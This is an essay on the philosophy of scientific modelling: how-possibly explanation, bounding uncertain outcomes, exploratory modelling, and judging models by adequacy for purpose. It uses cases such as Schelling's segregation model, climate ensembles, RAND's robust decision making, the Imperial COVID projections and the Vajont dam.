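In *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, Fumagalli objects that advocates of this view never explain which features of such a model are supposed to let us learn about real targets. Fumagalli argues that we learn only about the model unless we have further information about the target.

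If a tray of weak magnets sorted itself into two groups when shaken, no one would conclude that mild preferences can segregate a city. We take the checkerboard model more seriously because we know, from outside the model, that people have neighbours, care somewhat who those neighbours are, and sometimes move house.

Fumagalli therefore seems right that we learn nothing about the world from a model alone. But Schelling's readers had to add only a little information, which they already had. They did not need a map of Chicago or a survey of its residents to see that the checkerboard counted against a general belief about cities. If a minimal model is one that requires no outside knowledge, Schelling's is probably not minimal. Casini (2014), in *Not-So-Minimal Models*, takes a similar middle position in a study of two simulations of asset prices, arguing that a model with few links to the world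 can still help explain real events, provided that its results hold outside the model.

Anna Alexandrova and Robert Northcott made a different complaint in 2013, arguing that economic models do not explain and that we should distrust the feeling that they do. Alexandrova had studied the American government's auctions of radio frequencies in the 1990s, which many economists regard as a triumph of theory. The available models covered much simpler auctions than the one the government needed. The designers got ideas from these models, but then had to find out by experiment which rules worked together. On this view, a model is a source of hypotheses, and explanation starts when there is evidence that a hypothesis is true of the case at hand.

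This is hard to dispute for how-actually explanations. Verreault-Julien remarks that someone who asks why the financial crisis of 2007–8 happened has not received an answer if told that greedy bankers could have caused it. Defenders of how-possibly explanation mostly concede the point. Çevik (2025) writes that the dominant view among those who think economic models explain is that the models largely explain how-possibly. Priori (2025), in *Simulare per spiegare*, goes further and credits simulations of interacting agents with "genuine explanatory power" because they reconstruct plausible mechanisms. That phrase risks the confusion that Alexandrova and Northcott warn about, since a plausible mechanism may have had no part in what happened.

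But how-possibly explanations may still give us some understanding. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. A photograph of the fielder holding the ball against the top of the fence would prove that the catch was possible but leave the listeners as puzzled as before. Learning about the ladder would show them how he did it. Schelling's model is more like the ladder, because anyone can follow the moves and see why each household leaves. Verreault-Julien and Grüne-Yanoff, in *Understanding and how-possibly explanations*, also see room for agreement, since a how-possibly explanation can be correct as a claim about what is possible.

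### Does anything go?

The most damaging objection to how-possibly explanations is that they are too easy to produce. A clever modeller who is free to choose the assumptions can get almost any result, and can then say that the model was only meant to show what is possible. Brandon and others worried about "just-so stories". The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales for children, which also have the form of explanations, such as the one in which the camel gets its hump for saying "Humph!" when told to work.

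Verreault-Julien's account excludes Kipling's camel story only if the modeller says what kind of possibility is meant. A grumpy word turning into a hump is logically possible but biologically impossible. A modeller who claims that something is biologically possible must therefore defend a claim that Kipling never made, and critics can reply that the cause could not operate in a living animal. According to Knuuttila and colleagues, the philosopher John Norton, who is sceptical about much of the philosophical literature on possibility, thinks we should call something possible only where the evidence allows it.

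Showing that something is possible can be useless if everybody already believes it. Most people already believe that violent prejudice could segregate a city. Schelling's result was interesting because people thought mild preferences could not, and Krugman's was interesting because the standard theories traced trade to differences between countries. Showing that something is impossible can be just as informative to people who had thought it possible. For example, a model of a perpetual-motion machine that uses the actual laws of physics shows why the machine cannot run.

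It also matters whether the result holds when the assumptions change. Strictly speaking, one case is enough to prove that the sorting is possible, but that case is on a checkerboard. If the sorting depended on square plots or on one particular order of moves, we would have little reason to expect it in a town.

The small example above is fairly fragile. If the X household in the top left corner had made the first swap, nobody would have followed, because its only X neighbour would still have had three X neighbours out of eight. If households had wanted only one neighbour in five to be of their own kind, a single household would have followed the first, and the neighbourhood would have stayed mixed. Verreault-Julien reports, however, that Schelling's general result holds under a wide variety of changed assumptions, though it is sensitive to whether households have a sharp threshold or a preference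 that changes gradually as the neighbourhood does. The safest conclusion is therefore about people who will accept being in the minority up to a certain point and then leave. We would have to study a city's residents to establish whether they behave like that.

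## Can a model that cannot forecast still set bounds on what may happen?

Schelling's checkerboard shows one thing that mild preferences could do to a town, but people who have to plan usually want more than a single possibility. When nobody can predict the outcome, they at least want to know how good or bad it could get. Epstein lists bounding outcomes among the reasons to build a model. The usual method is to run a model with different numbers and report the lowest and highest results.

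### What a range leaves out

Suppose the world's deposits of a metal hold 100 times as much as people use this year. If use grows by a fraction r every year, the metal will last

n = ln(1 + 100r) / ln(1 + r)

years. An analyst who is unsure about growth tries every rate from 1 to 3 per cent, and finds that the metal will last between 47 and 70 years.

Now suppose manufacturers also need 3 per cent less metal each year to make the same goods. If demand for the goods grows by 3 per cent a year, the metal lasts about 105 years. If demand grows by 1 or 2 per cent, the metal never runs out, because the amount used shrinks every year and the total never reaches what the deposits hold. Every result is outside the analyst's range, even though the growth rates are the same as before.

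The range of 47 to 70 years covers uncertainty about the numbers put into the model (parameter uncertainty), but not about whether the model has the right equations and factors (structural uncertainty). The analyst could have found the longer lifetimes by trying a negative growth rate, but had no reason to try one in a model that treats demand for goods and demand for metal as the same thing.

*Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions* (Stainforth, Allen and colleagues, 2007) compares structural uncertainty to driving abroad. Someone who has driven only in Spain may expect different speed limits in South Africa but not expect everyone to drive on the left.

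Stainforth and colleagues address this question for climate models, which are large programs that simulate the atmosphere and oceans. In one experiment, researchers ran 408 versions of a single model with different parameter values and doubled the carbon dioxide in each. The change in winter rainfall around the Mediterranean ranged from a 28 per cent fall to a 20 per cent rise. Stainforth and colleagues call such a range a "lower bound on the maximum range of uncertainty", meaning the real range of possible outcomes is at least this wide. It may be wider because researchers had tried only some of the possible parameter values, and the models of the time left out processes that matter over a century, such as the carbon cycle. Adding models from other institutes helps less than one might hope, because their builders learn from the same textbooks, read one another's results and face the same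 limits on computing power.

The range where most of the 408 results fall is not necessarily the likely outcome, because the number of runs that give a result depends on how the modellers chose what to run. One parameter in these models is the speed at which ice falls through clouds. Suppose the plausible speeds range from 0.5 to 2 metres per second and the cloud is 1,000 metres thick, so the ice takes between 500 and 2,000 seconds to fall through it. Modellers could spread their runs evenly over the speeds or over the times. Both choices look neutral and neither involves any new knowledge of ice, but ice falls faster than 1 metre per second in two-thirds of the runs under the first choice and only one-third under the second.

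In slides for a talk, Stainforth calls the spread of results a "non-discountable envelope". Planners should not ignore anything inside it, but the outcome may still fall outside it.

### Possibilities instead of probabilities

A single credible model can be enough to show that we can't yet exclude an outcome. To exclude one, we need some reason to think that no credible model would produce it, including models nobody has built. Physical limits sometimes give us such a reason. Nobody can mine more metal than exists, and the sea can't rise more than the roughly 65 to 70 metres that melting all the ice on land would add. Bounds like these hold whatever the model's structure, but a range of 0 to 70 metres is too wide to be much use to a coastal town.

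In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz catalogues mistakes people make when they set bounds on what may happen. In one example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, based its 2001 range for future sea level only on simulations, although the models did not represent the melting of the polar ice sheets. The range therefore left out larger rises that no one had shown to be impossible. The panel later added upper bounds that did not come from those simulations alone.

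Betz's remedy is to report possibilities from climate models instead of probabilities. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) argues for distinguishing several types of possibility. Some outcomes are verified, meaning scientists have shown that they are consistent with what we know. Others are merely unrefuted. A town building a cheap sea wall might plan only for verified rises in sea level, while the designers of a nuclear power station on the same coast might want to withstand the unrefuted ones too.

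Running a model does not by itself verify anything. Climate models contain assumptions known to be false, and false assumptions can have impossible consequences. For example, assuming that a fluid has no friction implies that it exerts no drag. Betz concludes that a simulation shows its result to be possible only if the model and all its inputs are together consistent with current knowledge, and he doubts that climate, energy or economic models pass this test. In a conference paper, he suggests that simulations may be most useful for thinking up possibilities, which scientists would then have to justify in some other way.

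Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, thinks this is too cautious. Every model is idealised, and we can still use models that treat planets as points to work out how fast real planets move. Climate models from as far back as the 1970s predicted well how much warming would follow a given increase in greenhouse gases. Scientists also use models to work out how much past warming people caused. If models revealed only possibilities, scientists could conclude from these studies only that people may have caused it.

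Katzav replies, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, that the problem is not idealisation itself but that we often can't tell what a model's successes imply about its other results. Around 2010, modellers could make the Atlantic's overturning circulation collapse this century in their models only by adding about ten times as much fresh water as was estimated to have caused past collapses. The models' success with average temperatures did not show how much that fault mattered. Katzav also points out that a low probability is the wrong way to express some kinds of ignorance. We can call a supervolcanic eruption this century improbable because we know such eruptions are rare. We don't know whether Antarctic ice cliffs will give way and raise the sea substantially, and calling that improbable too would hide this difference in what we know.

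The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. In *Can we trust climate models?*, Hargreaves and Annan find it credible that the world will warm by around 2 to 4 degrees over this century, depending on emissions, and that the land will warm more than the oceans, but they find little evidence that predictions at fine scales can be trusted. Stainforth and colleagues also grant that much simpler methods support the models' results for global average temperature. Probabilities seem defensible for these large-scale temperature changes, but for winter rainfall in one region, modellers may honestly be able to offer only a list of possibilities.

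### Using a model nobody believes

In 1982, after Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British fleet took weeks to get there. During those weeks, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, challenged its combat modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what an insight was worth if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

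Steven Bankes of RAND later offered an answer in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), which separates two uses of models that people often confuse. A consolidative model combines what is known about a system and, once tested, can be used as a substitute for it. People run an exploratory model many times to see what different assumptions imply, without treating any one set of assumptions as correct.

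In an earlier paper, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) imagined what happens when people mistake the second for the first. Military chiefs commission a combat simulation that includes everything. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases, and nobody can tell why a small change sometimes reverses the result. The project then collapses and work starts on its successor. Bankes thought models grew like this because people who could not test a model's predictions judged it by how much it included.

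He proposed using the computer like a blackboard, which helps people work through an argument but isn't evidence for it. Suppose a city is considering a flood wall, and its engineers settle every doubtful point in the wall's favour. If the simulated wall still fails, the city can reject the wall even though no one believes the simulation is accurate. The argument works because the engineers know that any errors in their assumptions favour the wall.

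Bankes expected exploration to give approximate bounds, "an imperfect image of the complete envelope" that improves as people run more cases. Running only the extreme cases is no substitute for running many. A farm may do badly in both the driest and the wettest years but well in between, so two runs at the extremes would miss its best harvest.

### Robust decision making

Bankes's colleagues turned exploratory modelling into a procedure called robust decision making. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked for a water agency in Southern California, whose 25-year plan relied on more groundwater and much more recycled water but did not account for climate change.

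First, the agency and the analysts agreed to test the existing plan and some alternatives. They defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above the original estimate.

Then they ran a computer model of the region's water under 200 sets of assumptions about factors such as climate, the cost of imported water and the success of the recycling programme. The existing plan failed in about 120 of them.

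Next they looked for what those failures had in common. Most happened when three conditions occurred together: rainfall declined by at least 10 per cent, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The agency could then watch for these conditions, knowing that the plan usually did reasonably well if only one or two of them occurred.

Finally, they looked for plans that failed less often. Checking supply against demand every five years, and acting if the gap grew too large, cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years, which reduced the failures to 25.

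The procedure starts with a decision and identifies the assumptions that would make it a bad one. People who disagree about climate change can therefore agree on a plan, and Lempert and colleagues report that some of the agency's customers did. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert 2025) still describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

But a plan that fails in 120 of 200 cases does not have a 60 per cent chance of failing, for the same reason that the Mediterranean results were not probabilities. Counting failures also treats every case as equally important. If the chosen plan's 25 failures were all in dry futures, and dry futures turned out to be by far the most likely, a plan with 30 failures spread evenly could be safer. A large gap, such as the one between 120 and 25, is less likely to depend on how the analysts chose their cases.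 All 200 cases also came from one model of the region's water, so a fault in its structure would affect every plan's score.

The method is more convincing when it exposes an assumption that nobody had defended. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government began to share insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to continue the scheme, and two official bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, without the scheme, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied 17 parameters over thousands of runs and found that the level of this compensation was one of only two that mattered much. At almost any level above zero, the scheme saved money. The analysts did not have to predict what Congress would do to show that the official estimates depended on an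 extreme assumption about it.

### World3 and the limits to growth

*The Limits to Growth*, published in 1972 by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the most famous attempt to explore the whole world's future with a model. Their program, World3, linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its standard run, which kept existing relationships unchanged, industry ran short of resources, and output and then population fell steeply during the twenty-first century. When the team doubled the initial resources, growth lasted longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. Similarly, in the metal example, doubling the deposits at 2 per cent growth extends their life only from 55 years to 81.

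Meadows and colleagues denied making forecasts. They wrote that their graphs were not exact predictions for any particular year and showed only how the system tended to behave. That describes the individual runs fairly, but they also wrote that growth would certainly stop within a century unless the system changed in some major way. This claim covers every future without such a change, so it needs more support than a set of runs from one model.

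Critics at the University of Sussex challenged the structure of World3. Its runs with better technology mostly assumed one-time improvements, such as a large cut in pollution per unit of output. The critics found that if technology instead kept improving by one or two per cent every year, they could put off the collapse indefinitely. Defenders could answer that no improvement goes on for ever and that new technology takes time and money. Both positions are reasonable, and running World3 could not settle the disagreement, because the rate of improvement was an input to the model.

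Later researchers compared the runs with what happened. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data were close to the standard run. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found that newer data best fitted two other runs, one that assumes twice the resources and ends in collapse, and one that assumes strong technological progress and ends in a much milder decline. Most of the runs show similar growth until about now, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence about what comes next. The comparisons do count against the claim that World3 got the twentieth century badly wrong.

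### Half a million deaths

On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published a report on what COVID-19 might do to Britain and the United States. Their best-known figure was about 510,000 deaths in Britain if neither the government nor the public responded. They called such inaction unlikely, but they also wrote that they "would predict" this number of deaths, and many people took it as a forecast. When far fewer people died, some critics concluded that the model had failed.

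Britain went into lockdown a week after the report, so the projection's condition never held and the actual death toll could neither confirm nor refute it. The projected toll depended little on the details of Imperial's large simulation. With the team's R₀ of 2.4, the equation for z from Kermack and McKendrick's model implies that 88 per cent of people are eventually infected, compared with 81 per cent in the simulation. If 0.9 per cent of infected people die, either figure means roughly half a million deaths in a population of 65 million.

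Both calculations also assume that people carry on as normal. Imperial's rates would give about 75,000 deaths among Sweden's ten million people. Sweden never ordered a general lockdown, and it recorded around 10,000 deaths in 2020. But it did impose some restrictions, and many Swedes chose to stay at home, neither of which the scenario includes. The estimate was therefore far above the actual toll. It still wasn't a strict upper limit, because it did not count the additional deaths that would occur if hospitals were full.

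Ferguson and colleagues got a result more useful for choosing a policy when they simulated the milder option of isolating the sick, quarantining their households and shielding the elderly. In the simulation, this halved the deaths, but at the peak patients still needed about eight times as many intensive-care beds as hospitals could provide. Even if the model had overstated the need by a factor of four, hospitals would still have run out of beds. This argument, the kind Bankes had in mind, doesn't depend on the estimate of half a million deaths being accurate.

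Large enough errors in the model could still undermine the argument. Edeling and colleagues tested Imperial's program in 2021 and found that 19 of its 940 parameters mattered most, and that uncertainty about these could grow by up to 300 per cent in the results. They also found that varying the parameters did not fully account for the model's errors, so its structure and scenarios needed examination too. Voluntary caution might have reduced the demand for beds further. The report gave the government strong reason to doubt that the milder policy would protect the hospitals, but did not prove that the policy would fail.

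### The price of a tonne of carbon

Economists have argued most fiercely about integrated assessment models, which combine a simple model of the economy with a simple model of the climate. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in money, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in 2013 that these models were close to useless for policy because they created an illusion of knowledge and precision.

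Part of his complaint was about the discount rate, which converts future harm into today's money. At a rate of 1 per cent, $1,000 of harm in a hundred years counts as $370 today, and at 5 per cent it counts as less than $8. Economists disagree about the right rate, partly for ethical reasons, and a modeller can get almost any answer by changing the rate.

Pindyck's other main target was the damage function, the formula that says how much output the economy loses at each level of warming. One well-known version, used by William Nordhaus, makes the loss grow roughly with the square of the warming. Martin Weitzman added a term that hardly matters at first and then grows very fast. If T is the warming in degrees, the share of output lost is D/(1 + D), where

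D = (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754

and Nordhaus's version has only the first term. These are the losses:

| Warming | Nordhaus | With Weitzman's term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 7.9% | 50% |

We could not choose between the formulas using any data on warming of a degree or so, but they give completely different results for a catastrophe, which is what many people most want to insure against.

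Defenders such as John Weyant reply that the models are for working out what follows from given assumptions. For instance, they can show how much more it costs to cut emissions if some countries or industries are exempt, and that result may hold under many damage functions. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock add that American agencies have to weigh the costs and benefits of their rules, and that an agency with no figure for the cost of carbon emissions in effect uses zero, which is surely wrong.

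Both replies are good, but they defend different uses. Weyant's defends exploratory use, where false precision is not much of a danger. An agency that writes a rule needs a number. In 2021 the American government published values of $14, $51 and $76 a tonne, for discount rates of 5, 3 and 2.5 per cent, and $51 became the figure people quoted. The three values at least showed the effect of the discount rate. But they all came from the same group of models, so the spread from $14 to $76 does not account for a catastrophe the models leave out, just as the spread from 47 to 70 years did not account for thriftier manufacturers.

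Pindyck preferred to ask experts directly how likely various catastrophes are and how bad they would be. Nobody would mistake their answers for precise model output. But Betz considers it a fallacy to accept experts' probabilities without evidence that they can judge the question. Few experts have had any practice judging the effects of six degrees of warming.

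## How should a model be judged if prediction is not its purpose?

A model can be good enough for comparing climate policies but far too crude to put a price on a tonne of carbon, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is good overall. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should judge any model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

Scientists more often ask whether observations confirm a model. Parker points out that most models contain assumptions their makers know to be false, so no observation could show that such a model is true as a whole. People who believe the data have confirmed a model may also trust its other results, including some that the false assumptions make unreliable. Observations can support the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a stated purpose.

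### Succeeding once and succeeding reliably

Parker defines a purpose as a goal, which may be to predict, explain or teach something, or to do something practical, such as protecting a region from floods. Even when the goal is practical, the model usually helps by giving people knowledge they can act on. The goal has to be clear enough for people to recognise success. Two scientists who want to explain how a drug affects the brain may disagree about what counts as an explanation, and they have to settle that before they can judge a model.

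Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in an instance of use if and only if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if and only if people who use it in that way are very likely to achieve the purpose. Someone who glances at a stopped clock at the right moment learns the correct time, so the clock is adequate in that instance, but it is not adequate for that type of use because a stopped clock is usually wrong.

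Parker illustrates reliable success with a computer model of storm surge, the local rise in the sea when a hurricane is near. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center want to know whether the surge at certain places on the coast will exceed a hazardous level within the next 48 hours. The model is adequate for this purpose if forecasters using their usual method are very likely to get the answer right, given that their computers are working and the climate is like today's.

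A model's purpose determines which errors matter. Suppose a sea-level rise of 3 metres is hazardous. If the model predicts 4 metres and the sea rises 5, the forecasters are wrong by a metre but have issued the right warning. If the model predicts 2.9 metres and the sea rises 3.1, their error is a fifth as large, but they have failed to warn a town that floods. A measure of overall fit would rank the second result higher.

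### Users, methods and circumstances

Philosophers have written mostly about how a model relates to its target, but Parker requires a model to suit its target, its user, the method of using it, the circumstances and the goal all at once. Very accurate equations may explain nothing to people who find them too complicated to follow. A delicate physical model is no use for teaching in a room that vibrates. If one of a model's simplifications magnifies errors in the starting data, the model may predict badly until somebody finds a better way to estimate those data.

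Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, compare models to subway maps. Passengers don't mind that the map gets distances wrong, but they would mind if two nearby stations shared a single dot, because they would think they could change trains there. Someone who wanted to walk between stations would need a different map.

Parker's real case is a 2014 study of the Rhine delta in the Netherlands by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues. They wanted to screen and rank policies for flood protection and fresh water up to the end of the century, under an uncertain amount of climate change. Their model had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, but it also had to be fast, because the programme that would use it lasted five years. If the planners tried ten policies in each of thirty possible climates, the 300 runs would take almost six years at a week each, but less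 than a fortnight at an hour each. Haasnoot and colleagues also valued the model because it was transparent and easy to adapt, so they could explore policies with the people affected.

Haasnoot and colleagues couldn't test their model directly, since at most one of the possible climates will ever occur. Instead, they examined how they had built it and compared it with more complex models and past observations. For example, they checked whether it correctly put the water in important lakes above or below the level where serious damage begins. They also changed features of the dikes in the model and asked whether experts and local people found the resulting reduction in flood damage plausible. Parker notes that they never explain why passing these checks is enough. The plausibility check seems especially weak, because the experts may share the model's mistakes.

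Parker holds that a model with correct equations can still be inadequate for a particular use if the user can't follow them. This may seem to blame the model for the user's failings, but Parker replies that the verdict applies only to that use, and that the best remedy may well be to train the user or improve the method. This is a sensible answer, since a teacher choosing a model for Monday's class needs to know what will work with that class.

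### Using a model for something new

Suppose a lake gains 100 units of water a year and loses 90 through a river, so it rises by 10. A model that estimates a gain of 120 and a loss of 110 gets the rise right because its errors cancel. Engineers can use it to predict the lake's level. If they use the same model to decide how much water a canal could take from the river, they will overestimate the supply by 20 units.

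In *Different modelling purposes* (2019), Edmonds, Le Page and colleagues, who specialize in social simulation, list seven purposes for models. They say that anyone who takes a model built for one purpose and uses it for another has to justify it again. Although the code is the same, they may have to check the model in a different way or even rebuild it. Climate scientists have applied something like this rule. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how they gave some recent models less weight, or none, in estimating future warming, but not in estimating some other variables.

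In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins argued that modellers in population biology can't maximise generality, realism and precision together. A model with all three would need more measurements than anyone could make in a lifetime, and nobody could understand its results. A fishery scientist can make a realistic and precise model of one stock of fish, but it will not apply to others. The Lotka-Volterra equations are general and give exact numbers, but they leave out most of what happens to real animals. Levins preferred models that are general and realistic but predict only whether a quantity will rise or fall.

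This describes the choice modellers face when time and data are short, though it isn't a law of logic, since correcting a plain mistake may improve a model in every respect. A model that forecasts next year's catch in one bay will probably be too detailed to show why fish populations fluctuate in general. Projects that try to satisfy everyone can get into trouble for this reason. *Chimaera Modelling* (Edmonds, Hofstede and colleagues, 2025) uses the name of the mythical beast for projects whose elements, goals and philosophies conflict. It adds that modellers often talk about such projects but seem not to discuss them in print.

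### Tests for five purposes

Parker specifies what kind of standard a model has to meet but leaves the details to each case. The tests below draw on her account and on cases such as Hertz's experiments and Schelling's checkerboard, and no single author has proposed them as a set.

| Purpose | Test | A case that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Directing data collection | Did somebody measure something because of the model? | Maxwell's equations led Hertz to look for radio waves |
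| Illuminating core dynamics | Does the result survive in other reasonable structures? | The epidemic threshold remains when some people infect far more others than the rest do |
| Showing how something could happen | Did the model refute a claim that it was impossible? | Schelling's board produced segregation from mild preferences |
| Bounding outcomes | Did the modellers try other structures as well as other numbers? | Weitzman's damage formula, set beside Nordhaus's, widened the range of losses at 6 °C from a single 8 per cent to between 8 and 50 |
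| Informing policy dialogue | Did people who disagreed find out what they disagreed about? | RAND traced the dispute over terrorism insurance largely to an assumption about future compensation |

A false model can pass the data-collection test. The ether did not exist, but physicists' belief in it led Michelson and Morley to make a very informative measurement. But the test excludes measurements people would have made anyway.

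When a model is meant to show core dynamics, modellers should decide which other structures are reasonable before they see the results. Otherwise they can dismiss any structure that makes the result disappear. When a model is meant to bound outcomes, trying other structures makes the range more credible, but the outcome may still fall outside it because several structures may share a fault.

The how-possibly test requires that somebody believed the thing was impossible. A model used for policy dialogue can succeed without producing agreement. Two officials who learn that they disagree about how fast a disease spreads have gained something even if neither changes position. But a model can also mislead them about why they disagree. If their real disagreement is about whether the state should be allowed to close schools at all, and the model contains only infection rates, they may spend months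 arguing about the rates.

Modellers can try other structures before anyone relies on the results, but we can learn only afterwards whether a model guided a measurement, overturned a belief or clarified a dispute. If it did, that shows the model was adequate in one instance. We would need more cases to conclude that models of that type are reliable guides to what to measure or what to argue about.

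### The case for insisting on prediction

Prediction has an advantage over these other purposes, because anybody can see when a forecast has failed. A modeller who says a model was only meant for insight is much less likely to be proved wrong by events.

Parker's own advice could make the problem worse. Katzav had argued that it is usually unclear whether climate models are adequate for predicting long-term change to within stated margins, and that we should ask instead whether their results are real possibilities. Parker replied that identifying real possibilities is just another purpose. She suggests that when we can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose, we can ask whether it is adequate for an easier one. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to conclude from a model, but a less careful modeller could make a bold forecast, see it fail, and then use this advice to claim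 that the model had been a successful exploration all along.

The finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer described how such a retreat works in economics, and *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes the central passage. An economist, Q, builds a "bookshelf model", perhaps only to see what follows from certain assumptions. Other people then write that "Q shows that X", when Q has shown only that X follows from those assumptions. Gradually, some of them start to treat X as a plausible statement about the real world.

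Suppose a model assumes that depositors never panic, and deduces that banks can safely operate with very little money of their own. A lobbyist cites this result to a committee writing bank regulations. When a critic objects that depositors do panic, the lobbyist answers that all models have unrealistic assumptions. The lobbyist may add that whether the result is true is an empirical question, and that we must take it seriously until somebody refutes it. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon. People offer it as a guide to policy but defend it as mere theory when anyone questions it, so it never has to meet the standards for either.

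Friedman excused false assumptions in theories whose predictions hold up. His argument therefore doesn't support the lobbyist, who wants to be excused from checking either the assumptions or the predictions.

Requiring every model to predict would stop chameleons, but it would also rule out Schelling's checkerboard and Turing's embryo. It seems better to hold people to the purpose they claim. Edmonds and colleagues ask modellers to make clear which purpose they are justifying a model for. If Q's model is for exploring assumptions, people may cite it only for what follows from those assumptions. A lobbyist who wants to use it for regulation has a new purpose, and has to show that depositors behave closely enough to the way Q assumed.

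Judging models by their predictions disciplines modellers less than supporters of that test think. *Model-Based Policymaking*, which is about public health, notes that scientists have rarely suffered for inaccurate forecasts.

### Conditions that nobody can meet

A conditional projection can also avoid failure if its condition is never fully met. Imperial College's projection for an unchecked epidemic assumed that nobody would change their behavior. No country could fully meet that condition, which the philosopher Eric Winsberg calls "extremely convenient".

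We can still test such models approximately in places where governments took only mild measures. Winsberg looks at Sweden and at American states such as Florida, and finds that the models mostly appear to have overestimated both the number of deaths and how quickly they would come.

*Use and Misuse of Models in Pandemic Policy Advice* (2022) argues that the early pandemic models were adequate for supporting social distancing as a precaution. This is compatible with much of Winsberg's criticism. A model that greatly overstates deaths may still give a government good reason to take precautions, but it is not adequate for deciding whether months of distancing would do more good than harm.

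### Mistaking the model for the world

Honest modellers can also slip from claims about the model to claims about the world without noticing. Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe an imaginary country, model-land, where people judge simulations against other simulations and how often a result occurs in the simulations is its probability in the world. Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse the two. An economist who writes that "energy prices rise" may mean prices in the simulation or on people's bills, and readers often can't tell which.

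An event that a model leaves out cannot happen in model-land. Thompson and Smith call such events Big Surprises. Their example from economics is a family of models that many central banks used before the crisis of 2007–8. The models had no financial sector, so a banking collapse was impossible in them.

It is tempting to think that a model which is only slightly wrong will give results that are only slightly wrong. Thompson and Smith use the name "Hawkmoth Effect" for the failure of this hope in chaotic systems. May's population equation shows how it can fail. Suppose a modeller knows that a population starts at 0.2 and that r is 3.9, both exactly. The model leaves out only a few animals that arrive from elsewhere each year, equal to a thousandth of what the habitat could hold:

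| Year | Model | Population with arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 18 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.97 |

The model's forecasts are useful for over a decade and then worthless. A better measurement of the starting population would not help, because the modeller already has a perfect one. The model is still adequate for showing that crowding can make a population fluctuate erratically, because both populations keep varying over the same range, from about 0.09 to 0.98.

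Thompson and Smith describe two ways out of model-land. One works for what they call weather-like tasks, in which people use the same model for hundreds of forecasts and soon learn the outcomes. Forecasting exchange rates is such a task, which is why Meese and Rogoff could test their models so thoroughly. Forecasters can also learn when to stop trusting a model. For example, a detailed weather forecast for this date next year is less informative than a simple record of past temperatures for the date.

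Climate-like tasks have no such archive, because the outcome comes long after the model has gone out of use, or because the question arises only once. Thompson and Smith say that experts should then state openly how far they expect the model's results to differ from reality. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change did so in 2013. It gave a range that contained 90 per cent of its models' results for global temperature in 2100, but its experts judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling in that range. Their judgement raised the estimated chance of an outcome outside the range from one in ten to about one in three, a larger change than years of work on the models might have made.

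This depends on experts being able to judge such things, which Betz doubted. But anyone who presents the models' range unchanged is also making a judgement, because they are treating the models' structure as perfect, which is certainly wrong.

Thompson and Smith also warn against using a model just because it is the best available. They have worked with a network of aid organisations that has 72 hours after an alert to decide whether to release money and how to spend it. Forecasts of a heatwave in Pakistan are reasonably reliable several days ahead, so the organisations can act on them. For some other hazards, even the best forecast may contain almost no information, and telling the organisations to ignore it is then helpful.

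### What modellers owe to the people who use their models

Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard argued in 2022 that modellers have moral duties, throughout the modelling process, to make clear what a model is for and to assess whether it is adequate for that purpose. On this view, modellers who see the public misreading their work, as when newspapers report a conditional projection as a forecast, ought to correct the mistake even if they feel it isn't theirs. A sentence in the original report may not be enough for this.

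In their book, Winsberg and Harvard also say that the user's intentions ultimately determine a model's purpose. So a minister who treats a projection as a forecast is using the model for forecasting, whatever its makers intended. The makers' disclaimer may clear them of blame, but it doesn't make the minister's decision any safer.

*Modelling Objectively* (Cartwright and Ray, 2023) argues that clarity about a model's purpose is not enough, because everybody may agree on the wrong purpose. Its main case is the Vajont dam in the Italian Alps. Before the dam was built, engineers studied whether the rock on either side could support it, and they designed it with a system of 146 equations. They paid much less attention to whether filling the reservoir would make the mountain above it unstable, although local people knew the mountain for its landslides. In October 1963, a huge mass of rock slid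 into the reservoir and sent a wave over the dam, killing about 2,000 people in nearby towns and villages.

By then the engineers were also asking the right question, but the model they used to answer it was not adequate for that purpose. After they found a long crack in the mountainside, they commissioned a scale model to find out how high they could safely fill the reservoir. The gravel that represented the mountain slid more slowly than the real rock would, and the tests covered the collapse of only one half of the unstable mass at a time. The model gave a safe level of 700 metres above the sea, and the reservoir stood at that level when both halves fell together. Recent simulations suggest that the figure was up to 75 metres too high.

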